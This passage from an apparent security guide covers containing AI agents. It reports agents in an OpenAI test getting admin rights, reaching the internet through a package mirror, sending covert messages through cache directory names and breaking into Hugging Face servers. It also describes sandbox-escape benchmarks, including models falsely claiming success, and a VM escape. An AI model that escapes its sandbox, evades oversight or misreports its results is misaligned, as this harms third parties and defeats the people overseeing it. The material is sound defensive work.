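If the agent needs to build containers, it is simpler to run a second container service inside the agent's microVM than to put a filter in front of the socket. Administrator rights in the microVM cover only the guest. A request to start a container can include dozens of settings, several of which expose the host, and whoever writes the filter would have to understand all of them and keep up with new ones.

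Developers' machines also run package managers, build services, databases and command-line tools that are logged in to a cloud account. An agent that can reach any of these can use it to act outside the sandbox. A build service is a particular risk because it runs the project's build script, which the agent may have written. Checking that the request came from the right project doesn't make the script safe, so the build has to run in a sandbox too.

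Pillar lists the Docker finding as fixed but gives one advisory for all three products. A team using one of them should confirm that its version blocks the socket.

### A package mirror with internet access

A service elsewhere on the network can give an agent the same kind of help, as OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether an agent can turn a given software vulnerability into a working attack, and had switched off its hacking classifiers to measure the models' full ability. Most of the agents involved used an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

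OpenAI meant to keep these agents off the internet. They could install software only through an internal package mirror running JFrog's Artifactory. A mirror needs internet access because it downloads packages from public sites and keeps copies, so that its clients don't have to contact those sites.

The restriction failed because of a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets a caller make a server send requests to an address the caller chooses, over the server's own network connection. OpenAI's design relied on Artifactory contacting outside sites only to fetch packages. The agents found a way to make it contact other addresses, so they could use the internet without a direct connection.

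On 9 July, two agents separately gained administrator rights on the virtual machine around their sandbox. One of them then tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through Artifactory instead. Other agents had been on the public internet since the day before. Artifactory, a service the agents were permitted to use, was more useful to them for reaching the internet than a break in the isolation layer.

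OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks. On 8 May, an agent in training tried a request forgery against Artifactory because its task depended on files it couldn't download. That attempt failed, but others succeeded on 26 May. Around that time, an internal team noticed that an agent had gained forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents exploited a different flaw. When Artifactory renewed a credential, it didn't properly check the signature on the old one, so the agents could turn low-level access into administrator access. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

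Heavy agent traffic made Artifactory unavailable on 4 July, and the resulting investigation uncovered the administrator accounts. OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the vulnerable routes. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached a public website again. The repair had closed the known way to become an administrator, but the mirror still had internet access, and agents exploited it through another unknown flaw.

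GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) presents the credential flaw and the request forgery as parts of one escape, but by OpenAI's dates they were 12 days apart, with a rebuild in between. This matters to defenders because GitLab's version suggests that proper signature checks would have broken the attack chain.

### What the agents did through the mirror

Artifactory also allowed communication between agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly by creating directories in the mirror's cache and putting the messages in the directory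 names. This required only the permissions for installing packages. METR understands that Artifactory isn't designed to prevent such communication, so the agents didn't need a software flaw.

About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on their search for solutions. METR had to use AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts and warns that these agents made mistakes, so its figures are best read as estimates.

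On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them. The next day, agents uploaded datasets that Hugging Face's servers processed automatically. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the intrusion to two ways a dataset could run code during processing, one of them through a template in its configuration. Hugging Face had made the same mistake as the developers of the coding tools by letting its servers execute settings from someone with no right to run programs there.

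OpenAI found that the agents ran code on 41 of these servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from one compromised server process to administrator access across several clusters. The damage to customers appears to have been small. According to an account quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently related to the tests. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or published packages. It removed both ways of running code, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and tightened the rules on what its clusters will run.

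The mirror was dangerous to OpenAI as well, because other machines trusted the files in it. One agent sent a request that Artifactory parsed one way to determine where to fetch a container image and another way to determine where to store it. This parser disagreement within a single program caused Artifactory to store the agent's image under the name of a trusted one. Any test machine that later requested the trusted image could have run the agent's program, though OpenAI found no evidence that this happened.

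### Removing indirect access to the internet

After discovering its role in the attack, OpenAI required a microVM for every workload in that research environment, initially blocked all outbound traffic, and removed Artifactory from the environment. It now prohibits high-risk workloads from accessing the internet, either directly or through another service ("transitive" access). If they need web content for a specific workflow, they may use only a cached internet-access service. OpenAI also applies independent network controls at the sandbox and at the surrounding cluster, and has added restrictions to keep workloads from changing their own network limits.

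Of these changes, the ban on transitive access matters most for the July escape, because it applies even when nobody knows which service has a flaw. A microVM alone would not have helped, since the agents could have sent the same requests to Artifactory from inside it.

Some critics think OpenAI should never have connected the mirror to these sandboxes. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, is quoted in The Stack calling the agents' access to a caching proxy "entirely unnecessary". OpenAI says some workloads needed to install packages. Keirstead has the better argument for a test with fixed tasks, because the operator can install the packages before the agent starts and then disconnect the mirror. This is harder for a general coding agent, because nobody knows which libraries its next task will need.

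GitLab recommends that teams that keep a mirror block the routes a downloading client never uses, such as administration and credential renewal, and limit the mirror's outbound connections to the package sites it serves. A firewall outside the mirror should enforce this limit, because an agent that takes over the mirror could change the mirror's own settings. GitLab's general rule is that an allowlist gives a workload "the reach of any destination it can take over".

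Limiting the mirror to the sites it serves still leaves a gap if anybody can publish files on those sites, as they can on GitHub. The agents' main message board was in Artifactory's cache for GitHub. A mirror that may contact all of GitHub can also fetch an attacker's files. A stricter mirror serves only packages that somebody has already approved. A separate process that the agent can't reach downloads new ones.

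Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. That seems right for controls that only work if defenders find each flaw before an agent does. The claim is less convincing for removing a connection altogether, because the agent then has to find another route rather than another flaw in the same service.

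### Approved servers that pass data on

An agent may not need to take over an approved server to get information out of a sandbox. On 12 October 2026, the security startup AIR disclosed a flaw in the network filter of Vercel Sandbox, a service that runs code in isolated environments. Smalley (2026) describes in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* how the researchers sent a specially made certificate, a file that computers use to prove their identity, to a server on the sandbox's allowlist. The certificate made that server send a request containing information from the sandbox to another server, which the researchers controlled.

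The filter checked the destination correctly, since the sandbox contacted only the approved server. The filter's designers had assumed that data sent to an approved server would stay there. Vercel told AIR that it needed time to find a fix and didn't immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. AIR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, but couldn't rule it out.

Vercel can't change how other companies' servers process certificates. If an agent presents the certificate while setting up an encrypted connection, a proxy might prevent this leak by making its own connection to the server and never forwarding the agent's certificate. But servers also look up addresses they find in other kinds of input, such as links in chat messages, which they fetch to show previews. So an operator should assume that anything the agent can read may leave through any approved server the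 operator doesn't control.

Shortening the allowlist reduces the number of such servers, and keeping secrets out of the sandbox reduces what can leak through them. If the agent has to call a paid service, for example, a proxy outside the sandbox can add the access key to each request. The agent never receives the key, so it can't send it elsewhere, but it can still use the service, so the proxy needs its own limits. Project 7's notes remain exposed because the agent needs to read them.

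### Finding everything that has to be trusted

A team can find these indirect routes by working outwards from the agent. Let *T*₀ contain only the processes that the agent controls directly. Each further step adds the programs that the previous ones could influence:

*T*ₙ₊₁ = *T*ₙ ∪ {programs that read files from, or accept requests from, a member of *T*ₙ}

The team stops when a step adds nothing new. Every program on the final list is part of the trusted base unless some other control would contain it if the agent took it over. In the worst case, the agent can do anything that any program on the list can do. For OpenAI's sandboxes, the first step would have added Artifactory, and the second every internet server Artifactory could contact.

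The list of file readers has to include programs that run later or on other machines. An operating system can record which processes open files in the project directory, but a week of such records won't include a build server that runs once a month or a colleague who copies the project to a laptop. For services, the team needs to include local sockets and shared caches as well as network addresses. For project 7, the result might look like this:

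| Program | What it takes from the agent | What it can reach | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code editor | Settings and interpreters | A colleague's files | Run helpers in the agent's sandbox and mount settings read-only |
| Build server | Build scripts | The login for publishing releases | Build in a microVM without the login |
| Container service | Requests | The whole host | Run a separate service inside the microVM |
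| Package mirror | Requests | The internet | Install packages beforehand and disconnect it |
| Notes database | Queries | Every project's notes | Use the restricted `agent_7` role |

Each repair either removes the program from the list or reduces what it can reach. Either is usually more reliable than trying to remove every flaw from the program. If neither is possible, the team has to patch and monitor the program as carefully as it would the sandbox.

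Credentials need the same treatment. At OpenAI, many workloads shared one Artifactory credential, so revoking it would have affected all of them, and its use didn't show which agent was responsible. The harness can instead issue a credential for each task, limit it to what the task needs and revoke it when the task ends. This would have limited what one agent could pass on to others, but it wouldn't have prevented the July escape, because OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new workloads by then.

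A credential an agent steals can also outlast the run. On 19 July, agents using a different model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the Artifactory cache, and used it to regain administrator access. That day, agents also stole tokens from a compromised machine and used the machine's access to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for credentials. After a compromise, a team therefore has to fix the flaw, replace the keys and clear every shared store the agents could write to.

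Protecting settings from writes still leaves a large category of executable files exposed, namely the code the agent was asked to write. Somebody will eventually run that code, and mounting it read-only would make the agent useless. The harness can reduce the risk by returning only the kinds of files the task calls for and by showing a person any change to build scripts or other automation. The rest of the code should run first in an environment like the agent's own, without access to project 8 or the login for publishing releases.

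## Testing whether the checks and the sandbox hold

The team still has to test these repairs. The database role might have an unnecessary grant, or the new file wrapper might still follow a link. A computer can test a wrapper thousands of times a minute. Testing a sandbox takes longer because it requires a skilled attacker, though that attacker can now be another agent.

### Testing a wrapper against its invariant

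An ordinary test checks one chosen value, such as `../project-8/budget.txt`, so it covers only the attacks its author thought of. In property-based testing, the developer writes an invariant, a statement that must hold for every input, and describes what inputs look like. A library then generates hundreds of examples in search of one that breaks the invariant. If it finds one, it shortens it as far as it can.

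For `list_notes`, the invariant is that the agent's value never changes the structure of the query. In Hypothesis, a Python library for such tests, it might look like this:

```
fragments = ["2024", "1", " ", "=", "OR", "AND",
             "(", ")", "'", ";", "--"]
values = lists(sampled_from(fragments)).map("".join)

@given(values)
def test_structure_never_changes(year):
    try:
        query = build_query(year)
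    except ValueError:
        return                       # the wrapper refused the value
    assert shape(query) == shape(build_query("2024"))
```

The function `shape` parses the query and blanks out the literal values, so that two queries that differ only in having 2023 or 2024 have the same shape. It should use the database's own parser, because another parser might read the query differently.

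The test builds its values from fragments of SQL because random characters rarely form working SQL. Eleven random printable characters spell `2024 OR 1=1` about once in 95¹¹ ≈ 6 × 10²¹ tries, while seven random picks from the list above spell it once in 11⁷, or about 20 million. Twenty million tries would still be slow, so the test also fails when a query no longer parses. A parse failure shows that the value has affected the syntax, though it isn't an attack by Su and Wassermann's definition. With this added check, an empty string or a stray parenthesis is enough to expose the pasted template, and the library finds the fault almost at once.

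If the wrapper uses a prepared statement, the test only has to record the query text the wrapper sends and check that the text is the same for every value.

For `read_note`, the invariant is that every opened file is inside `/notes/project-7`. To test this, the developer can put a different random string in every file outside the directory and fail the test if any of those strings appears in a result. This also catches hard links to those files, which a check on paths would miss, and error messages that quote a file. The test shouldn't rely on the wrapper's own path function, because it would then miss mistakes in that function. For tools that write, the test can compare everything outside the directory before and after each call.

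Several of the file flaws described above needed a link that a previous call had created, so testing only single calls in a clean directory would miss them. The test should also try sequences of operations, such as creating a link, renaming a directory and then reading a file. If a small test directory allows ten different operations, there are only 10⁴ = 10,000 sequences of four, which is few enough to run them all.

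A test for check-to-use races can run a second process that keeps swapping a directory for a link, but a rare race may not show up in an hour. It is more reliable to record the wrapper's system calls and check that it never looks up the same name twice.

### Fuzzing through an agent

Fuzzing also runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs, but many fuzzers use feedback from each run to choose the next input. An input that reaches new or dangerous code becomes the starting point for further changes. *VIPER-MCP* applies this idea to the prompts that lead an agent to call a tool:

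1. It traces how a tool's arguments could reach a dangerous function, such as one that runs a shell command, fetches a web address or opens a file.
2. It works out which tool each such path belongs to, since a server may offer many similar ones.
3. A language model writes prompts intended to make an agent call that tool with a harmful value.
4. The agent runs on each prompt, and a modified copy of the server records whether the value reached the dangerous function.
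5. The system keeps the most successful prompts and changes them, either to steer the agent to the right tool or to get the value past a check.

In a scan of 39,884 public repositories, the system produced working attacks on 106 previously unknown flaws, 67 of which had CVE numbers when the results appeared. Its false positive rate was 0%, compared with 24.6% to 43.1% for two existing scanners, partly because it reports a flaw only after exploiting it. Its false negative rate was more impressive, at 7.7% compared with 63.8% to 73.1% for the other two.

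*VIPER-MCP* notes that the agent's model may refuse a harmful value or rewrite it into a harmless one. Including the model makes sense when testing whether an outsider can misuse a well-behaved agent. An adversarial agent would send the value unchanged, so a team testing what such an agent could do should leave out the model and send arguments straight to the wrapper, which is also much faster.

### Scans of public tool servers

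Researchers have also scanned public servers in bulk, mostly with static analysis, which examines source code without running it. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) lists several such studies. In an early one, Hasan and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,899 open-source repositories but tested no running servers.

Most of the 2026 scans are larger, but they give very different impressions of how common flaws are. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) used two general code analysers and counted any weakness they flagged. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) looked for servers that let an agent use the server's own access to files. In *Unsafe by Flow*, Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026) traced data both from arguments to dangerous operations and from outside sources into a tool's results, then reviewed the findings by hand.

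| Scan | Sample | Finding | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MCP-in-SoS* | 222 repositories | 191 flagged | 86% |
| *My Credentials, Please* | 4,292 servers | 2,818 flagged | 66% |
| Hou and colleagues | 15,452 repositories | 424 flagged | 2.7% |
| Hou and colleagues | 15,452 repositories | 87 confirmed by manual review | 0.6% |
| *VIPER-MCP* | 39,884 repositories | 106 flaws confirmed by a working attack | 0.3% at most |

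The highest and lowest shares differ by a factor of about 300, mainly because the scans count different things. A weakness flagged by a general analyser may be in code that no agent can reach, whereas *VIPER-MCP* counts only three types of flaw, and only when an attack works. The shares also depend on the denominator. The 2,818 servers in *My Credentials, Please* are 66% of those it could analyse but 13.4% of the 21,097 listings it started from. Even confirmed rates vary widely. ToFu confirmed bugs in 43% of its 273 servers, but it counted any breach of a tool's own description, including unescaped output.

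Hou and colleagues chose findings that were suitable to report to developers, so the 337 flagged servers they didn't confirm may include real flaws, and the low figures aren't an estimate of how many servers are safe. Scanners also miss flaws, often because they don't recognise where a tool begins. Hou and colleagues sampled 100 Python projects and 100 JavaScript or TypeScript projects, and found that only 54 of the Python projects and 30 of the others declared their tools in the most direct way. A scanner that recognises only that pattern would find no tools to trace in the rest.

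Researchers can measure what a scanner misses by running it on confirmed flaws. Hou and colleagues' scanner found 30 of 32, more than any of the four other scanners did. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* offers a larger set, with 53 known flaws in 45 servers.

Running a server can reveal flaws that static analysis misses. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) compared the two methods on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Running the servers in a sandbox exposed all seven of those written in JavaScript, which static analysis missed. Nine servers are too few to estimate a general rate, and many public servers won't start, so they can't be tested this way. *My Credentials, Please* tried 7,222 servers and started 86.3% of the Python ones, 72.7% of those written for Node (a system for running JavaScript)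 and 11.9% of the Rust ones.

Padilla avoided that problem by testing servers that were already running on the internet. In July 2026, he confirmed 640 servers, tested 414 and found 68 reportable flaws, including SQL injection and path traversal. Of the servers he tested, 91.8% lacked OAuth, a standard way to check who is calling. Some of his evidence is indirect. For example, he inferred one server-side request forgery from a response that took 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3, a delay that could have other causes. He also works alone and designed the testing tool himself. When he published, 19 of the 68 advisories were public, so others can check only those.

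Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one round, 41.6% had disappeared three days later. A rate measured on such a changing population goes out of date quickly, and it is little help in judging any one server. A team that relies on a server is better off running its own invariant tests on it, and can use a scanner's alerts to decide where to start.

### SandboxEscapeBench

Invariant tests suit a wrapper because a developer can specify what it should do with every value. A sandbox has to withstand any program, so researchers test it by having an agent try to escape. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026), by a team mostly from AISI, introduces SandboxEscapeBench for this purpose.

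Each test takes place in a container inside a virtual machine. The agent has a shell in the container, usually with administrator rights, and must read a secret string from a file that is in the virtual machine but outside the container. An agent that succeeds has escaped the container but is still inside the virtual machine, which protects the real host. The agent knows its goal but not which weakness the researchers have planted. Only the exact string counts as success, which matters because some models falsely claim success. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 70% of its failed runs.

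Of the 18 tasks, four involve the orchestration software that manages groups of containers, eight involve the container runtime and its settings, and six involve the kernel. An expert rated each task from 1 to 5 for difficulty, and two others independently gave similar ratings. A level 1 task has an obvious misconfiguration, such as an exposed container service, that a professional could exploit in under ten minutes. A level 5 task would take one to two hours. Every task uses a known type of weakness, and the two runc flaws described earlier are both rated level 3.

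The first round tested nine models with five runs per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per run. GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Both escaped every time at levels 1 and 2, about 40% of the time at level 3 and never at levels 4 and 5. Many runs cost about a dollar.

The paper's current version contains a second set of figures for the same models. Its full table gives Opus 4.5 an overall rate of 52%, counts fewer of its runs and includes two escapes in five runs of a level 5 task. The main text's figure of zero for that level is therefore out of date. Opus 4.5 also solved 10 of the 18 tasks (56%) at least once, which is higher than its overall rate because a task counts as solved even if most runs failed.

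The results also varied widely between tasks. At level 3, Opus 4.5 solved two tasks in every run and another in four of five runs, but never solved the remaining four. Its 40% average therefore doesn't describe its chance on a typical task, because it could exploit a weakness either fairly reliably or not at all.

Low scores sometimes reflected stopping early. GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27% of runs, but in 92.3% of its failures it stopped using its tools before it ran out of tokens. Claude models continued until they reached the limit. Success rates rose steadily with the number of tokens. When the researchers told Opus 4.5 which weakness to look for, its success rate on the hard tasks doubled, so finding the flaw had been a large part of the difficulty. GPT-5 gained little from the same hint.

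### Four ways out that nobody planned

While building the benchmark, the researchers assumed that an agent could reach the secret only through the weakness they had planted, but models found four other ways. Two used default login details for the virtual machine, one a well-known password and the other a well-known key. In the other two, a model exploited a different flaw in the same outdated kernel because it was easier to exploit than the intended one.

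The researchers turned off password logins, replaced the default key, and removed the unneeded kernel feature and a container capability. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* concludes that gaps easily get into container setups, even when security-conscious teams design them. A team that tests its own sandbox should therefore read the records of successful escapes, which may reveal a flaw in the real system that the test wasn't designed to find.

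The models in the first round found no new vulnerabilities, and Marchand and colleagues concluded that a correctly configured, up-to-date container runtime was still suitable for these models. The evidence for this was weak because every container had a known flaw, and an agent that could escape through that flaw had no reason to look for a new one.

### The same tasks with newer models

After publishing the first results, the researchers ran newer models with a limit of 100 million tokens, 40 times the original. The table shows the share of runs that ended in an escape.

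| Model | Token limit | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 14% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 100% | 87% | 66% | 0% | 47% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% | 33% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 71% | 0% | 47% | 68% |
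| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 86% | 30% | 87% | 84% |

Mythos Preview solved every task at least once. It failed in 14 of its 90 runs, and in all 14 the sandbox had crashed, typically early in the run. These crashes often follow an attempt to exploit the kernel, which can bring down the whole virtual machine if it goes slightly wrong, so they aren't evidence that the sandbox contained the agent. In a real deployment, a crash might alert somebody, but an automatic restart would give the agent another try.

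Some of the improvement over the first round comes from the larger budget, so the table doesn't show how much better the newer models are. Mythos Preview also did far better at level 5 than at level 4, so a task's difficulty for a human expert is a poor guide to its difficulty for an agent.

The benchmark shows that agents can exploit known weaknesses in containers when told to. The instructions described the agent as a well-meaning researcher with permission to do whatever the challenge required. Nobody was monitoring the container, and the agent had no need to hide. The results therefore don't show how often an agent would try to escape during normal work, or whether a defender would notice in time. They also don't cover escapes from the virtual machine itself.

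### An attack on a virtual machine

The auditing company Trail of Bits tested that last barrier in August 2026. Its paper *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* describes how a company researcher asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to break out of an ordinary QEMU virtual machine on his own Linux computer. The test had three stages, and he patched the computer further after each of the first two.

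At first, the computer ran an outdated kernel with a publicly known flaw. No public exploit existed, so the agent wrote one. About an hour into the test, it tried the exploit and froze the entire computer.

The researcher then installed every kernel update that his version of Debian Linux offered. The agent found that a library providing the virtual machine's network connection still had a known flaw. It escaped by combining that flaw with another bug, which the library's developers had fixed without labelling it a security problem.

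For the final stage, the researcher built the newest versions of QEMU and the library himself, leaving out every feature he didn't need. Over about 12 hours, the agent tried several approaches that failed, then escaped using four flaws. Three were previously unknown. Linux kernel developers had already fixed the fourth, but the fix hadn't reached his system because nobody had recognised it as a security issue.

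Trail of Bits counts three escapes, but only two were complete, because the first attempt crashed the computer without giving the agent control. The researcher is confident that the first exploit would have worked after some revision, and he is probably right, since the next two attempts succeeded.

The agent needed little guidance, and the researcher mainly restarted the computer when it locked up. But the test setup made things easier for the agent. The agent ran on the host and logged in to the virtual machine from there, so it may have been able to learn details of the host that an agent inside would have had to guess. It also kept its notes when the virtual machine crashed. The researcher accepted this setup because he could check the final exploit for cheating. He had also turned off the host's protections against processor flaws. The agent tried to take advantage of that, but the method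 was too unreliable, and the final attack didn't use it.

This result comes from one researcher, one computer and one model, so it can't give a success rate. It shows that a fully updated virtual machine can fail against an agent that finds vulnerabilities itself. The earlier conclusion that up-to-date containers are suitable isolation therefore no longer holds for the strongest agents, because containers expose more of the host kernel than virtual machines do.

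The flaws the agent found but couldn't use are evidence for hardening. A flaw in QEMU's display code was useless because the virtual machine had no display. A flaw in the host's printing service didn't expose the secret because AppArmor, a Linux access-control system, blocked the service's access to the necessary files.

The researcher also tried Firecracker, which has far fewer devices. The agent again locked up the machine through kernel flaws that already had fixes, but it didn't escape. He calls Firecracker a substantially harder target and thinks the agent might have succeeded with more time. He recommends limiting how long an agent can work and starting each job in a fresh environment. Results from SandboxEscapeBench support the time limit, since success rose with the number of tokens.

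### What standard defences change

*ExploitGym*, by Wang, Schiller and colleagues, allows a comparison across many more flaws than the two in printing and display. It is the benchmark that OpenAI's agents were attempting in July, and it contains 898 real vulnerabilities, of which 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each one, the agent receives a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to turn them into an attack that runs forbidden code.

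The researchers first ran all the tasks with some standard defences turned off, then turned them on and had each model retry the tasks it had solved. One defence places a program's code and data at random memory addresses, so that an attacker can't predict where to find them. Another puts a secret value in memory that changes if an attacker overwrites the area around it. The JavaScript engine has its own sandbox, and the kernel tests restrict user namespaces, the feature that exposed the flaw in Cowork's virtual machine.

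| Model | Ordinary programs | JavaScript engine | Kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |

Four weaker models solved a total of 38 tasks without the defences and none with the defences. The defences stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's attacks and 94% of GPT-5.4's, so they were least effective against the most capable model.

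These percentages probably overstate the effect. Each model had one attempt per task, and agents don't succeed every time, so some of the second attempts would have failed even with the defences off. The researchers didn't run that comparison. They also didn't repeat tasks that had failed the first time, so the totals with defences might be slightly too low.

The two-hour limit also matters. In a longer test with the defences off, Mythos Preview reached 204 successful attacks after six hours and was still finding more, while Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour.

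The totals also leave out attacks that used a different flaw from the one the researchers provided. GPT-5.5 ran forbidden code in 210 tasks but used the intended flaw in only 120. Wang and colleagues exclude the other attacks to keep the comparison fair. A real attacker can use any flaw, so an operator who patches or blocks one can't assume the program is safe.

All of these tests ran with the model providers' safety filters off. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any task. Such filters protect a deployment only if the agent's model has them and they detect the attack.

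### What it means when no run succeeds

A team that tests its own sandbox hopes to see no escapes. How reassuring that is depends on the number of runs. If each run independently has a chance *p* of success, the chance that all *n* runs fail is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* for which this would happen only 5% of the time:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Runs without an escape | 95% upper limit on the chance per run |
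|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Marchand and colleagues use a slightly different method, which gives 43% for five failures. Either way, an agent that failed five times might still escape almost half the time. If the Firecracker attempt counts as a single run, it puts almost no limit on the agent's chances of escaping, so the better reason to trust Firecracker is that it exposes little code.

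An upper limit of 1% per run still leaves a substantial risk for an agent in daily use, because it runs many times. As with check-to-use races, 300 attempts at 1% each have about a 95% chance of including at least one success. However many clean runs a test records, its result is compatible with a 95% chance of an escape in the same number of future runs.

A useful guarantee therefore takes far more tests than one might expect. Suppose a team wants to be 95% confident that the chance of any escape in its next *N* runs is below 5%. It then needs *n* clean test runs, where

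*n* = *N* × ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58*N*

For 1,000 future runs, that is about 58,000 tests. A large company could afford them at a dollar each, but the calculation assumes the future runs will be like the tests.

A sandbox that holds in every test run may still be exploitable, because the upper limit on the attack success rate applies only to the model, budget and configuration tested. GPT-5 failed in all five of its runs on the 2024 runc flaw, while GPT-5.4-Pro, with 40 times as many tokens, succeeded in all five. More failed runs of GPT-5 would have lowered its upper limit without revealing that the flaw was exploitable.

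Teams also need to check failed escape attempts before counting them as evidence that the sandbox holds. If the model refused the task or gave up early, or if the environment crashed, the run provides little evidence about the sandbox. The simplest safeguard is to plant a known weakness in a copy of the sandbox and give the same agent the same budget to find it. If the agent doesn't find the weakness, its failure to escape from the real configuration is very weak evidence that the sandbox is secure. If it does, the team has some evidence that the test could have detected a weakness of similar difficulty.

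The test copy should match the real system in everything the agent can reach, including shared folders, local services and the package mirror. It also needs another layer of isolation around it, as in SandboxEscapeBench, in case the agent escapes the sandbox. The team has to repeat the tests when it adopts a new model, raises the token limit or changes the sandbox, because the earlier results no longer apply to the system in use.

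## Limiting calls that are well formed but harmful

A user asks the agent for project 7 to delete note 412, an old duplicate. The agent sends this:

```
{"name": "delete_note", "arguments": {"id": 421}}
```

An agent's call to delete note 421 from project 7 can destroy the only copy of this year's budget even when every check works correctly. The decoder finds one whole number, as the schema requires, and the wrapper binds it to a prepared statement. The user and the database role both have permission to delete any of the project's notes. The sandbox lets the request through because deleting notes is the tool's purpose.

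None of them compared the call with the user's request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found the same gap in everyday work. Several participants had seen agents do more than they were asked while staying inside the workspace they had been allowed. A program can compare a call with the request only if the request is in a form it can check, such as a list of note numbers. Without that, the team can still limit the harm a wrong call does.

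### Smaller tools, quotas and a way back

One option is to give the agent a tool that can do less. For example, `delete_duplicate` could take two note numbers and delete the first note only if both contain the same text, so an agent that picks the wrong pair destroys no text. An adversarial agent would try `421, 421`, since every note is identical to itself, so the wrapper has to refuse equal numbers. It also has to lock both notes while it compares and deletes, or two simultaneous calls could each delete one copy.

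The harness can also grant permissions for a single task. If the user selects note 412 on the screen, the harness records that number and refuses calls that name any other note. This works because the number comes from the user's click, not from the agent's interpretation of the request.

A quota limits the total damage. If each call deletes one note and the harness allows five calls per task, the agent can delete at most five notes in a task. An adversarial agent will delete the five most valuable notes, and it may start another task to delete five more, so the harness should count deletions per project and per day. Quotas do little to protect secrets, because one call can reveal a password.

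Deletion can also be made reversible. `delete_note` marks a note as deleted, and a separate process that the agent can't reach removes it 30 days later. Somebody has to notice the loss before then, and an adversarial agent would choose notes that people rarely open. Disclosures can't be reversed this way.

### Progent's rules over argument values

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that checks every tool call against rules about the tool's name and arguments. Say the user tells the agent to do what `tidy-up.txt` asks, and that note lists two duplicates. After the agent has read it, the policy might be

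```
allow read_note   when file = "tidy-up.txt"
allow delete_note when id in [412, 415]
```

For each call, Progent first checks the tool's `forbid` rules and blocks the call if one matches. Otherwise it checks the `allow` rules, runs the call if one matches, and blocks it if none do. This process doesn't use a language model, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result.

A language model does write the policy. It starts from the user's request, which here justifies only reading `tidy-up.txt`, and may propose a new policy after a tool returns a result. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all calls that policy *P* allows. Progent accepts a new policy *P*′ automatically only if

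*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

Progent tests this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a logical formula. The solver looks for a call that *P*′ allows and *P* doesn't. If it finds one, the change is an expansion and needs approval. Adding the two deletions is an expansion, and so is adding note 421 in response to a planted instruction. The operator can have Progent accept all expansions, deny them all or ask a person. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can only shrink.

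Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and ASB, two collections of simulated tasks in which tool results contain planted instructions. AgentDojo covers banking, messaging, travel and office work. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, acted as the agent and wrote the policies, and Progent accepted every policy expansion. Without Progent, 39.9% of the attacks in AgentDojo and 70.3% of those in ASB succeeded. With it, the shares were 1.0% and 3.9%. On AgentDojo, the initial policy alone reduced the share to 2.5%, and careful human review of the policies reduced it to zero. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools that closely resembled legitimate ones.

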